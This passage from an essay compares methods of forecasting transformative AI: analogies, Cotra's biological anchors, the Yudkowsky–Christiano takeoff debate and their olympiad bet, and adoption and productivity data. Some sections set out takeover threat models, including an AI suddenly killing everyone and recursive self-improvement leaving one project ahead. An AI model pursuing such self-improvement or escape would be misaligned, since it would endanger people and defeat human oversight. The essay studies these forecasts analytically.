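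Gentner and colleagues wrote a program based on this theory, the Structure Mapping Engine, which finds analogies by matching relations. Yudkowsky doubts that people find analogies the way the program does. He estimates that if programs like it were accurate models of human reasoning, all of science up to 1900 would have taken only about a million mental steps. His objection concerns how people find analogies, so forecasters can still use Gentner's distinction to judge an analogy they already have.

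The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two conditions for a good argument by analogy. First, in the known case, the shared features must be clearly connected to the feature being predicted. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no important difference that would break it. An argument that meets both conditions is plausible but may still be wrong.

| | Electricity | Humans and chimpanzees |
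|---|---|---|
| Feature shared with AI | Users have to reorganise their work | The design of a mind improves |
| Prediction for AI | A delay before output rises | Large gains in ability without vastly more hardware |
| Connection in the known case | Well documented in factories | Likely, but language and numbers explain part of the gain |
| Could it hold for AI? | Yes where people do the reorganising, doubtful where AI does | Yes if engineers can improve minds at least as well as natural selection did |

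The comparison with electricity applies to a hospital whose staff have to learn new ways of working, but not to an AI company's own research. Even where it applies, it gives reason to expect a delay but doesn't establish how long the delay would be.

The comparison with chimpanzees supports a narrower claim than Yudkowsky needs. It suggests that better algorithms could plausibly bring large gains, and he has a good reason to think engineers could find them. Natural selection can't plan ahead, so it has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, which engineers design easily. But the gap between chimpanzees and humans doesn't show how far intelligence could rise above the human level.

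Yudkowsky cites evidence of human limits. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and people write computer programs with brains that evolved for making bows and outwitting each other. He sees no reason why minds should suddenly become much harder to improve just above the human level. His claim that AI would speed up its own improvement comes from a causal model and has no counterpart in evolution, because natural selection did not get better at improving brains as brains became more intelligent.

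Bartha's conditions also explain what is wrong with many popular analogies about the dangers of AI. People compare AI to an alien species, an engineered virus or a chimpanzee raised from infancy that attacks its keeper as an adult. They could just as well choose a golden retriever, which grows up friendly. Neither animal is evidence about AI unless AI shares whatever made the animal dangerous or friendly. Such comparisons can still explain an unfamiliar idea or convey how someone imagines the future. To get evidence from them, a forecaster would have to collect all the relevant cases, including those that support the opposite conclusion.

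### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy combines a comparison with biology and an explicit causal model. Its question is when someone will be able to afford enough computing to train a transformative AI. Cotra took several guesses about the amount from biology, which she called biological anchors. The main ones start from the human brain and, in outline, multiply three numbers:

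computing for training = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The first number is the computing power needed to run a neural network comparable to a brain. The second depends on how long the AI has to act before it can tell whether it did well. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which criticises the report, Yudkowsky gives the model's figures as about 10¹⁶ operations per second and 10¹³ rounds of training. Training would take 10²⁹ operations if each round lasted one second, about 10³⁴ if it lasted a day, and about 3 × 10³⁶ if it lasted a year. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model when Cotra wrote, had taken about 10²³.

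Another anchor was the computing done by the brains of all animals throughout evolution, nearly all of it in tiny worms called nematodes. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them. She then estimated how quickly AI companies would raise their spending, computing would get cheaper, and better algorithms would reduce the amount of computing needed. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), she put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052.

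### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters. One is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated from the retina that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and AI to match people at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but AI still did not match people.

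Yudkowsky thinks AI will arrive when people can afford as much computing as it needs, and that Moravec knew only how much they could afford. Forecasters can extend that rising trend, but nobody has a graph of how the amount AI needs falls as researchers learn more about how to build it. A brain shows only how much computing natural selection ended up using, not how much engineers will need.

Yudkowsky compares Moravec's argument to one about energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI as soon as a computer can draw 20 watts, because people know that chips and brains use energy differently. He says that chips and brains also use computation differently, and that forecasters miss this only because they don't know how either one turns computation into intelligence.

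This is a good argument against taking a brain's computing as the exact amount AI will need, but a weaker one against using computing at all. By 2020, researchers had found that neural networks improve in a regular way with more computing, so computing had what Bartha would call a known connection to performance. Energy had no such connection, apart from the computing it powers.

Yudkowsky also mentions an old joke, Platt's law, that forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away. A report from 2020 with a median of about 2050 fits that pattern. The match is a reason to look for bias, but it doesn't identify a mistake in the calculation.

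In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy asks whether the estimate is at least a rough upper limit, since natural selection is blind and engineers with as much computing as it used should be able to do at least as well. Yudkowsky has already answered a similar argument from Moravec by saying that, if it were right, supercomputers would be better at matching the agility and vision of spiders. He adds that the method Cotra describes might not work at any size. He suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3, trained in the same way, would stop improving at a level not far above GPT-3's.

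But Yudkowsky had also said that the estimate was predictably too high, because researchers would find cheaper methods. His imaginary opponents point out that he can't easily hold both views, since the estimate could be too low if the method might never work. Yudkowsky admits that they have a point and separates two claims: the biological estimate reveals very little about dates, and his own view of AI, which doesn't rely on that estimate, implies that Cotra's dates are too late.

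In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky objected that Yudkowsky had wrongly given the impression that the report assumes transformative AI will come from present methods. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the weaknesses critics had found but still thought the method useful for setting limits. Anyone who doubts that AI could arrive this century has to explain why even very large amounts of computing would not be enough, while someone who expects it within ten years for other reasons can accept the limit and keep the earlier date.

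### What went wrong with the forecast

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. A year later, Davidson added AI's help with AI research to the model, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reviews the forecast using a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared Cotra's and Davidson's numbers with Epoch AI's measurements. They had expected the effective computing available for training, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

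The table shows how much each part of the error matters. It assumes that transformative AI needs 10¹² times as much effective computing as GPT-3, roughly the gap that Alexander describes, and that growth stays constant. These assumptions leave out much of Cotra's model, so the table doesn't reproduce her date.

| Growth rates used | Computing, per year | Algorithms, per year | Together | Years needed |
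|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both as expected | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
| Only computing corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 18 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.4× | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 |

By contrast, a tenfold error in the biological anchor moves the date by less than two years at the expected rate of growth and by about one year at the measured rate. The anchors that critics found strangest hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Alexander finds that the result barely changes if every anchor is dropped except the human brain, with tasks lasting hours to days. He can't tell whether this was good judgement or luck. Crox used Epoch AI's numbers in Davidson's version and got a date of 2030.

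The most damaging number in Cotra's model came from AI research. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had found that by 2019 an image-recognition program needed 44 times less computing to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a program from 2012, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra reduced the figure to about 1.3 because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test like this one, and she thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements. Cotra's number therefore also relied on a failed comparison, between one narrow task and AI as a whole, although it looked more like a measurement than an analogy. She had acknowledged spending less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

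One of Yudkowsky's objections came close to identifying the mistake. If the computing needed for a task halves every two to three years, it should have fallen about 50-fold between 2006 and 2021. Researchers using 2006 methods with 50 times as much computing should then have been able to match any AI of 2021. Yudkowsky found this unbelievable, since researchers in 2006 could hardly train networks with many layers. He concluded that new kinds of methods would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander sees no such change in methods by 2026. He says AI improved much as Cotra's model described, only faster, and that Yudkowsky was right that her dates were too late.

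### Using several models

In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that forecasters combine several models and reference classes rather than choose between the inside and outside views. They then adjust the result for what they know about the case. For AI, the models and reference classes might include Hanson's growth modes, the spread of electricity, a model of AI research and a trend in what AI can do.

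Combining estimates helps most when their errors are independent. Cotra combined several biological anchors but used the same rate of algorithmic progress for all of them. That rate turned out to be too low, so every anchor gave too late a date, and no choice of weights could have corrected the error. Yudkowsky had warned that doing "a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways" would not fix the forecast. An estimate that didn't depend on algorithmic progress, such as a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, would have been a better check than another anchor.

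A forecaster also has to decide which estimates to leave out. A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue insists that anyone unsure about AI should move their estimate towards Moravec's date, because it is the only base rate available. Yudkowsky gives it no weight, for the same reason that he would ignore a forecast based on 20 watts. If two reasonable models give 2035 and 2045, their average is 2040, but adding a third that gives 2100 and has nothing to do with AI moves the average to 2060. Bartha's conditions give a forecaster a reason to reject a comparison before seeing which date it supports.

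The adjustment at the end needs a causal argument too. A forecaster who starts from the forty years that electricity took might shorten the delay for office work but keep it for hospitals. How much to shorten it depends on how much of the delay came from working out new methods, which AI could help with, and how much came from replacing buildings and machines.

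## Which method has forecast better

Hanson asked for systematic data on which ways of reasoning about the future had turned out right. Researchers have collected such data on students' essays, railway budgets and pay disputes. For AI, they have only a few predictions whose dates have passed, mostly by people who used more than one method.

### Students, railways and disputes

In their work on the planning fallacy, Buehler and colleagues asked students when they would finish a task and later found out when they had. Besides the theses, they studied shorter tasks:

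| Task | Predicted | Actual | Finished by the predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| School work the student meant to finish within a week | 5.8 days | 10.7 days | 37% |
| Other tasks for the same week, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 days | 9.2 days | 43% |
| A school project for the next two weeks | 6.0 days | 7.1 days | 44% |

The averages leave out work that was still unfinished when the researchers last asked, so the true delays were longer. The students weren't just trying to look good, because some of those in the one-week study knew the researchers would check their accuracy, and they were as optimistic as the rest. On average they felt 74 per cent sure of finishing their school work on time.

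The students thought aloud as they made their forecasts for the two-week project. About 74 per cent of their thoughts were about the future, nearly all of them plans, and only 7 per cent were about past experience. In another experiment, the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the new prediction, and the optimism disappeared.

Removing a bias does not always make forecasts more accurate. The thesis students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could. On average, they finished 7 days after that date and 22 days after their best estimate. But the typical size of the error, whether early or late, stayed at about 23 days, because more of the worst-case dates were much too late. People who forecast other students' work relied more on past experience and overestimated how long it would take.

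The students' own estimates also helped predict which of them would finish sooner, since predicted and actual times for the theses had a correlation of 0.77. Adding three weeks to every estimate would have removed nearly all of the average error without changing the students' order. This supports Kahneman and Tversky's proposed correction, which uses both the record of past cases and the forecaster's own estimate.

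The same correction could easily make an AI forecast worse. The students were planning their own work, and people who do that tend to be too optimistic. Most AI forecasters are predicting what others will do, and many have expected progress to be slower than it was. If they had added time to allow for the planning fallacy, their errors would have been larger.

PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes how planners have applied the outside view to construction, under the name reference class forecasting. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, did this for the British government in 2004. His figures for railways implied that planners should add 40 per cent to a budget for an even chance of staying within it, and 57 per cent for a four-in-five chance.

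Edinburgh's tram line was an early case of forecasting with the outside view. Its planners expected a cost of £320 million, including 25 per cent for unforeseen problems. Flyvbjerg's percentages implied that £357 million had an even chance of covering the cost and £400 million a four-in-five chance. The line cost about £776 million, even though the builders made it shorter than planned. The outside view was closer than the plan, but even its higher estimate was only about half the final cost.

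A single case is weak evidence of a method's accuracy. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared reference class forecasting with two common alternatives on real projects. One alternative simulates the project from its separate activities, and the other extrapolates its final cost and date from its progress so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time. This is close to a comparison of the outside view, a causal model and a trend, but the projects were of a familiar kind with many finished examples. Yudkowsky recommends the outside view for such projects in *Planning Fallacy*, so he would have expected this result.

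Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested forecasts based on fewer and looser analogies. They described eight real conflicts to experts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a company takeover, and asked which of several listed decisions the parties would make. Some experts used only their judgement. Others listed similar conflicts they knew of, rated how similar each one was, and said which decision its outcome matched. An administrator then used the decision matched to the highest-rated conflict as the forecast.

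Experts who relied on judgement were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. Experts who used structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time. This rose to 60 per cent among those who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, though they may have done better because they knew more about conflicts.

This procedure partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint about reference class tennis, because the experts had to rate similarity and did not choose the final forecast. But the experts only had to pick from a short list of decisions, whereas a forecaster of transformative AI needs a date or a growth rate, and nobody has direct experience of anything very similar. Green and Armstrong compared analogies with unaided judgement, so their result doesn't show how analogies would do against a causal model.

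### "Science by voodoo doll"

Yudkowsky's best-known apparent failure is his 2008 attack on AI designers who relied on the resemblance between neural networks and brains. He called this "science by voodoo doll" and compared it to building a computer in the shape of a little person and hoping it would get up and walk. He wrote that the approach would not work unless the network was as similar to human brains as human brains are to each other.

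Critics say that Yudkowsky dismissed the technology that succeeded, since the most capable AI systems are now neural networks, even though these differ greatly from brains. One critic called this possibly the most important prediction for him to have got right. Critics also object to his reasoning, arguing that aeroplanes fly although they resemble birds much less than birds resemble each other, so an inventor can reproduce an animal's ability without copying everything else about the animal.

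His defenders answer that he was attacking only the argument that networks would become intelligent because they resemble the brain, and that they could still become intelligent for some other reason. The same network that learns to write English would learn no English if engineers trained it only on chess, so the resemblance isn't enough. When readers accused him in 2008 of inventing an opponent, he named a company that had raised millions of dollars on such claims. He added that he respected researchers who understood what their networks could and couldn't do.

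Some defenders also suggest that he might have expected neural networks to succeed but kept quiet because he thought them unsafe. If so, nobody can judge his forecasting by his public statements, whether they were right or wrong.

The defence works for the voodoo remark but not for everything he wrote at the time. In the same essay, he made a claim about technology, that nobody would succeed in designing AI unless they could explain, without mentioning the brain, how their method would produce intelligence. Engineers have since trained networks that write software and solve olympiad problems, and they still can't give much of an explanation. Elsewhere that year, he listed running advanced neural networks on powerful computers among the ways people persuade themselves that they can build AI without understanding intelligence.

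One writer compared AI to flight, arguing that someone who knows only that birds fly needs a theory of lift to build a flying machine. A critic replied with the example of the Montgolfier brothers, who saw fabric rise over a fire and built a hot-air balloon by testing what worked, even though they wrongly believed that the smoke lifted it.

AI researchers made progress in a similar way, by training larger networks, measuring the results and keeping what helped. Yudkowsky's mistake was therefore in his causal model, which assumed that theory had to come before success. Those who trusted the comparison with brains better predicted which technology would work. But people had made the same comparison in the 1980s, when networks could do little, and they could not work out from it how much computing power and data they would need or when they would have it.

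Yudkowsky acknowledged a related error in September 2021, when he wrote that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the picture I argued to Hanson". He took this as a reminder that events can be more extreme than the part of a forecast someone feels sure of. Hanson could reasonably conclude from it that if AI can improve greatly as companies train larger networks, it can transform the economy before any system redesigns itself, which gives rival companies more time to keep up.

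### Smooth trends against sudden change

In the same month, Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI progress with Paul Christiano. Christiano expected the world economy to double over four years, at about 19 per cent a year, before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until an AI became powerful enough to kill everyone, perhaps within seconds.

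Christiano and Yudkowsky both appealed to earlier technologies. Christiano compared AI to semiconductors, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels and most other inventions. He thought Yudkowsky was comparing it to nuclear weapons, which arrived about as suddenly as Christiano could imagine AI arriving. Christiano's causal argument was that a slightly worse version of a technology normally comes first and already has a large effect. When an industry is important, investors pay for many small improvements, so few large ones are left for anyone to find all at once.

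Yudkowsky answered that an earlier version may contain 95 per cent of the technology but have almost none of its effect. Chimpanzees share most of the machinery of the human brain but have not travelled even a tenth of the way to the Moon. Fermi's reactor produced hardly any power an hour before it became self-sustaining, although it was already close. He also expected regulation to keep weaker AI from changing the economy much. A company might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but trials and approval would take as long as before.

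Christiano thought evolution was a poor guide to AI progress because it had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, while AI companies would try to make every version useful. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still showed that a small change to a brain's design could bring abilities across many fields at once.

Yudkowsky and Christiano could measure progress in one case, the board game Go. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, and Yudkowsky thought this was the sort of jump Christiano's view made unlikely. In the ratings Christiano looked up, Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year, and AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. Go programs had therefore made 16 years of progress at the old rate in about five years, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. Faster hardware explained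 at least two of those years. Christiano first estimated a lead of about five years and later revised that to about ten.

Christiano granted that this was a large departure from the trend. He argued that it did not count against his view, because few people had worked on Go before DeepMind, so a well-funded team could make progress quickly. Yudkowsky worried that someone who likes smooth graphs can always find a measure in hindsight that makes a surprise look smooth. Christiano pointed out that the graph he used dated from 2014, and asked Yudkowsky for a prediction that would distinguish their views before AI transformed the world.

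Yudkowsky and Christiano found it surprisingly hard to agree on a prediction to bet on. Yudkowsky named three events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion being spent on training one AI, and the economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ended. Christiano didn't expect the first two either. He was willing to bet on the third, but Yudkowsky would win that bet only just before the end of the world.

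### A wager on the mathematics olympiad

They settled on the smaller question of whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) would reach the gold-medal standard within the time limit. Each year the IMO sets six difficult problems for school students from around the world.

Christiano first put the chance of a machine winning gold at 4 per cent. He then went through ten recent contests, imagining how a very good automatic theorem prover would do. He thought four of them were probably out of reach, four were hard but possible, and two were contests he could picture the machine winning. In several of those years, it could have missed two problems and still got gold. He raised his estimate to 8 per cent, about the same as that of forecasters on Metaculus. Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on the question, said at least 16 per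 cent.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano set out beforehand how the result should change people's minds. Yudkowsky had given an AI a 16 per cent chance of winning gold and Christiano had given it 8 per cent, so a gold would favour Yudkowsky by two to one. No gold would favour Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to one. A reader who trusted the two equally would give Yudkowsky 67 per cent of the weight after a gold and 48 per cent otherwise. Christiano later agreed with a commenter that this update was too strong, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question very carefully.

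He also said that gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 per cent, and of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced an AI that had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. Official judges reviewed Google's solutions, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* (2025). OpenAI said it had tested its model under the same rules as the students. Christiano accepted that the condition had been met, so Yudkowsky won.

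Other forecasts had been less accurate. In 2021, Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher who announced the company's result, had forecast that AI would score 30 per cent on MATH, a much easier set of competition problems, by July 2025. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* quotes a post in which he recalls thinking that everyone else was too optimistic.

The gold medal is weak evidence about which method forecasts better, partly because the 2025 contest had unusually many easier problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. He rated the five problems that AI solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth at 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower. In 2024, a Google system had already solved a problem rated 40, and in the spring of 2025 another had solved one rated 30. Because each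 system had only one attempt at each problem, the gold medal showed that AI had become more reliable, but not that it could solve harder problems than before.

Christiano had foreseen this possibility, warning that an AI would get four attempts and that one of the contests might be easy. He therefore made a separate forecast, giving a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and set a rule for choosing that problem. Under the rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was the sixth, and neither company's AI solved it.

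AI systems reached gold in stages. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four problems, enough for silver. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and that the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later a single model worked from the original text and finished within the time limit. In 2021 Christiano had suggested that a company might win a lesser medal, enjoy the publicity, and then make a larger effort to win gold. He described the steps fairly well, though he thought gold so soon was unlikely. Yudkowsky better predicted how soon gold would come, but the way it came looks more like the gradual progress Christiano expected.

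Christiano had also noted beforehand that AI's olympiad results offered hardly any trend to extrapolate, and that the wager did not test his claim that progress is smooth where investment is heavy, because few people had worked on theorem proving. Yudkowsky's 16 per cent mainly reflected his view that surprising things happen in AI and that people shouldn't be confident they won't. He had not derived it from a model of self-improving AI. One commenter gave 30 per cent and explained it as an intuition. If the outcome showed which method was right, it would favour that intuition over both men's reasoning.

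The most detailed forecast in the discussion came from a former olympiad medallist who had helped to judge a similar contest. This commenter considered each type of problem separately, and thought that existing methods could probably solve most geometry problems and that the easiest combinatorics problems would probably be within reach by 2024. In a year like 2015, an AI might therefore score 35 points without coming close to solving the sixth problem, which was about combinatorics. In 2025, both AIs scored exactly 35 points and failed on the sixth problem, which was again about combinatorics. However, they were general language models, and the commenter had expected special-purpose programs to reach this score. Breaking the task into parts therefore predicted the result better than it predicted which kind of AI would achieve it.

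### Forecasts that were too fast and too slow

*AI 2027* contains far more predictions than Yudkowsky or Christiano published. It is a scenario that describes AI's progress month by month from 2025, based on trends, a causal model of AI research and the forecasters' intuition. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. On the predictions it could measure, AI had progressed at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. For example, in the scenario AI scores 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best actual score that summer was about 75 per cent. The project judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on course.

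If AI kept progressing at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the superhuman coder would arrive about 35 months after the scenario's publication instead of 23, moving it from March 2027 to about March 2028. But the first year provides little evidence about the most disputed part of the forecast, in which AI speeds up AI research. Even in the scenario, that effect is still small in 2025, so the grades mostly measure how well the forecasters extended current trends.

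The forecasters also graded their own predictions. To their credit, they published the scenario beforehand and admitted that it had been too fast. But they had to decide how to convert a missed score into a pace of progress, and whether a prediction about unreliable AI assistants had come true, so another grader could give different marks for the same year.

Expert panels have erred in the opposite direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and experts in various fields how likely an AI was to reach gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3 per cent and the experts 8.6 per cent. On four questions about AI tests, including this one, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 per cent and the experts about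 25 per cent.

The institute later set up a standing panel. Recent test results suggest that the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026).

Superforecasters are known for starting from base rates, so their worse results on these tests are some evidence that base rates misled them about AI. The evidence is limited because superforecasters also consider the details of each case, and because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's short-term questions. AI companies also work hardest on improving test scores, so a forecaster who was too pessimistic about an olympiad medal may have been right, or even too optimistic, about how soon AI would raise economic output.

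### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts looked for a base rate relevant to the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky. *Discontinuous Progress in History* (2020) examined nearly 40 trends, such as ship size, bridge length and the power of explosives. For each new record, it calculated how many years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. For example, if ship length had grown by one metre a year and a new ship was 120 metres longer than the last record, it was about 120 years ahead of trend.

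"Discontinuous progress in history: an update" found ten events that put at least one measure of technological progress more than a century ahead of its past trend, and many smaller or less certain jumps. The ten included the *Great Eastern*, a steamship far bigger than any before it, and a material that carried electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier superconductors.

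Large jumps are therefore real but uncommon. They are probably rarer than in the study's sample, because the researchers chose many of the trends after people suggested that they contained a jump. This favours Christiano's view as a starting point but does not rule out Yudkowsky's, since he gives a specific reason why AI would be an exception.

The result also depends on what the researchers measured. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of trend in explosive power per kilogram, but there was no clear jump at first in explosive power per dollar because the early bombs were so expensive. An AI could likewise improve suddenly on one test while the cost of doing useful work with it fell steadily. Christiano and Yudkowsky were interested in effects on the world, which technical measures reflect only partly.

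### How many forecasts it would take

The IMO wager was one of the few clear disagreements that Yudkowsky and Christiano could resolve within a few years. It would take many more like it to separate them. Suppose they answered a series of unrelated questions, always giving 16 and 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky's figure was the right one. On average each answer would then supply

0.16 × log₂(16/8) + 0.84 × log₂(84/92) ≈ 0.05 bits

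of evidence in his favour. Odds of 20 to one amount to 4.3 bits, so he would need about 87 questions. If Christiano's figure was right, he would need about 106. Questions on which the two differed more would settle things faster, but those are the ones they could not find.

Forecasting questions about AI are related, because faster progress in language models improves results in mathematics, programming and science at the same time. A forecaster who predicted progress that was too slow on four such tests may have made only one mistake.

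Even a clear winner among forecasters would not show which method to use, because few forecasters rely on only one. Christiano used past technologies, a causal argument about investment and his reading of old exam papers. Yudkowsky used evolution as well as his model of self-improvement. To compare the methods, researchers would have to assign them as Green and Armstrong did, by asking some forecasters to work from past cases and others to build a model, and have someone else score the forecasts.

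## Evidence that would decide, and what it shows so far

An observation can help decide between two forecasts only if they gave it different probabilities beforehand. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if A is right ÷ probability of the observation if B is right

After seeing the observation, a forecaster multiplies the odds of A by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same, however striking the observation seems.

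Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and gradual economic change are equally likely. The table uses made-up probabilities to show how three observations would change that opinion.

| Observation | Probability if change is fast | Probability if change is gradual | Likelihood ratio | Chance of fast change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US growth stays below 4% a year until 2029 | 90% | 98% | 0.92 | 48% |
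| Growth passes 10% in some year before 2036 | 40% | 1% | 40 | 98% |
| Growth never passes 10% before 2036 | 60% | 99% | 0.61 | 38% |

Slow growth until 2029 should hardly change the forecaster's view, because both forecasts predict it. A single year of 10 per cent growth would be nearly conclusive evidence for fast change, but the absence of such a year would be only moderate evidence against it.

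The actual participants in this debate also agree about the next few years. In 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their *AI 2027* colleague Thomas Larsen wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Narayanan and Kapoor. All five expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs. Today's growth figures are consistent with what Kokotajlo predicted, so they aren't evidence against him.

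The next table compares predictions from the three kinds of forecast. Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor did not make a separate forecast for every row, so some entries are what their arguments imply.

| | Past jumps in growth | Past technologies | Causal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption and its effects | Modest gains until machines can do most jobs | Use spreads first, and output rises after years of reorganisation | Modest gains while people still do some essential tasks |
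| Speed of AI research | No specific forecast | AI helps, but other limits remain | Acceleration if the feedback is strong enough |
| World output | Ordinary growth, then a jump within a few years | Gradual gains over decades | Explosive growth if AI replaces nearly all labour, otherwise little change |
| Who has the lead | Rivals keep up | No specific forecast | In Yudkowsky's version, one project leaves the rest behind |

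### Adoption, and what users get from it

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a sample of firms whether they use AI. From December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17 and 20 per cent said they did, and between 20 and 23 per cent expected to be using it within six months, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By August, the share using AI ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest, according to Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*.

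Estimates of AI adoption depend on what the survey counts. Most firms are small, so a count of firms gives little weight to the large employers that use AI most. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Workers may also use AI when their employer does not report it. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey in which about 41 per cent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.

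The Census Bureau also changed its survey question in November 2025, from asking about AI use in "producing goods or services" to asking about its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used AI only for its accounts might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, so a graph that joins the two sets of answers would exaggerate the growth in adoption.

Even without the break, forecasters can extend the figures in very different ways. Firms' own plans imply a rise of about 3 percentage points every six months, which would put half of them using AI in about 2031. Allen finds that adoption, measured with the old question, had grown by 68 per cent in a year. At that rate, half of firms would be using AI within two years.

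Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish access to a technology from the work people reorganise around it, so they would learn little from faster adoption. AI seems to have spread faster than electricity did in American factories, but the two are measured differently. A firm counts as a user of AI if it uses AI for anything at all, while the electricity figure is the share of factory power that came from electric motors, which was 5 per cent about twenty years after Edison's first stations.

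The effect on output is more informative. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software. Using records of when developers used AI tools, they compared the commits (saved changes to code) of adopters with those of similar developers, before and after adoption. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40 per cent. The cumulative increase reached 140 per cent with interactive coding agents and 180 per cent with agents that work on their own.

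Much less of this work reached users. Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by 180 per cent, but projects rose by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Each release therefore took more than twice as many commits as before. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still need people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. This is the number that determined the ceilings in the weak-link model of growth, and 0.25 is half the value assumed in the main table there. The same formula gives much lower ceilings at 0.25, even if AI becomes infinitely productive at its own tasks:

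| Share of tasks AI does | Highest output at 0.5 | Highest output at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times today's | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 4.6 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

This is good evidence against forecasts that assume faster programming leads directly to economic growth. It is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because Davidson and others also expect the need for human work to limit output until AI can do nearly everything. A better test is whether releases catch up as AI takes over testing and review. If they caught up within two or three years, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to explain why reorganisation had been so quick. If they still lagged in ten years, despite much better AI, that would favour the comparison with electricity.

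*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), an earlier and broader study, found a smaller effect. It used a program to identify AI-written functions in more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States and that this raised programmers' quarterly output by 3.6 per cent. That figure covers developers who made little use of AI as well as those who relied on it, so it doesn't contradict the larger effects among people who adopted the newest tools.

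### Whether AI speeds up AI research

Faster AI research would distinguish between the forecasts earlier than economic growth would, because in most causal models of an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up research before it transforms the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor think other limits will prevent faster research from leading to superintelligence, but they have said they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI.

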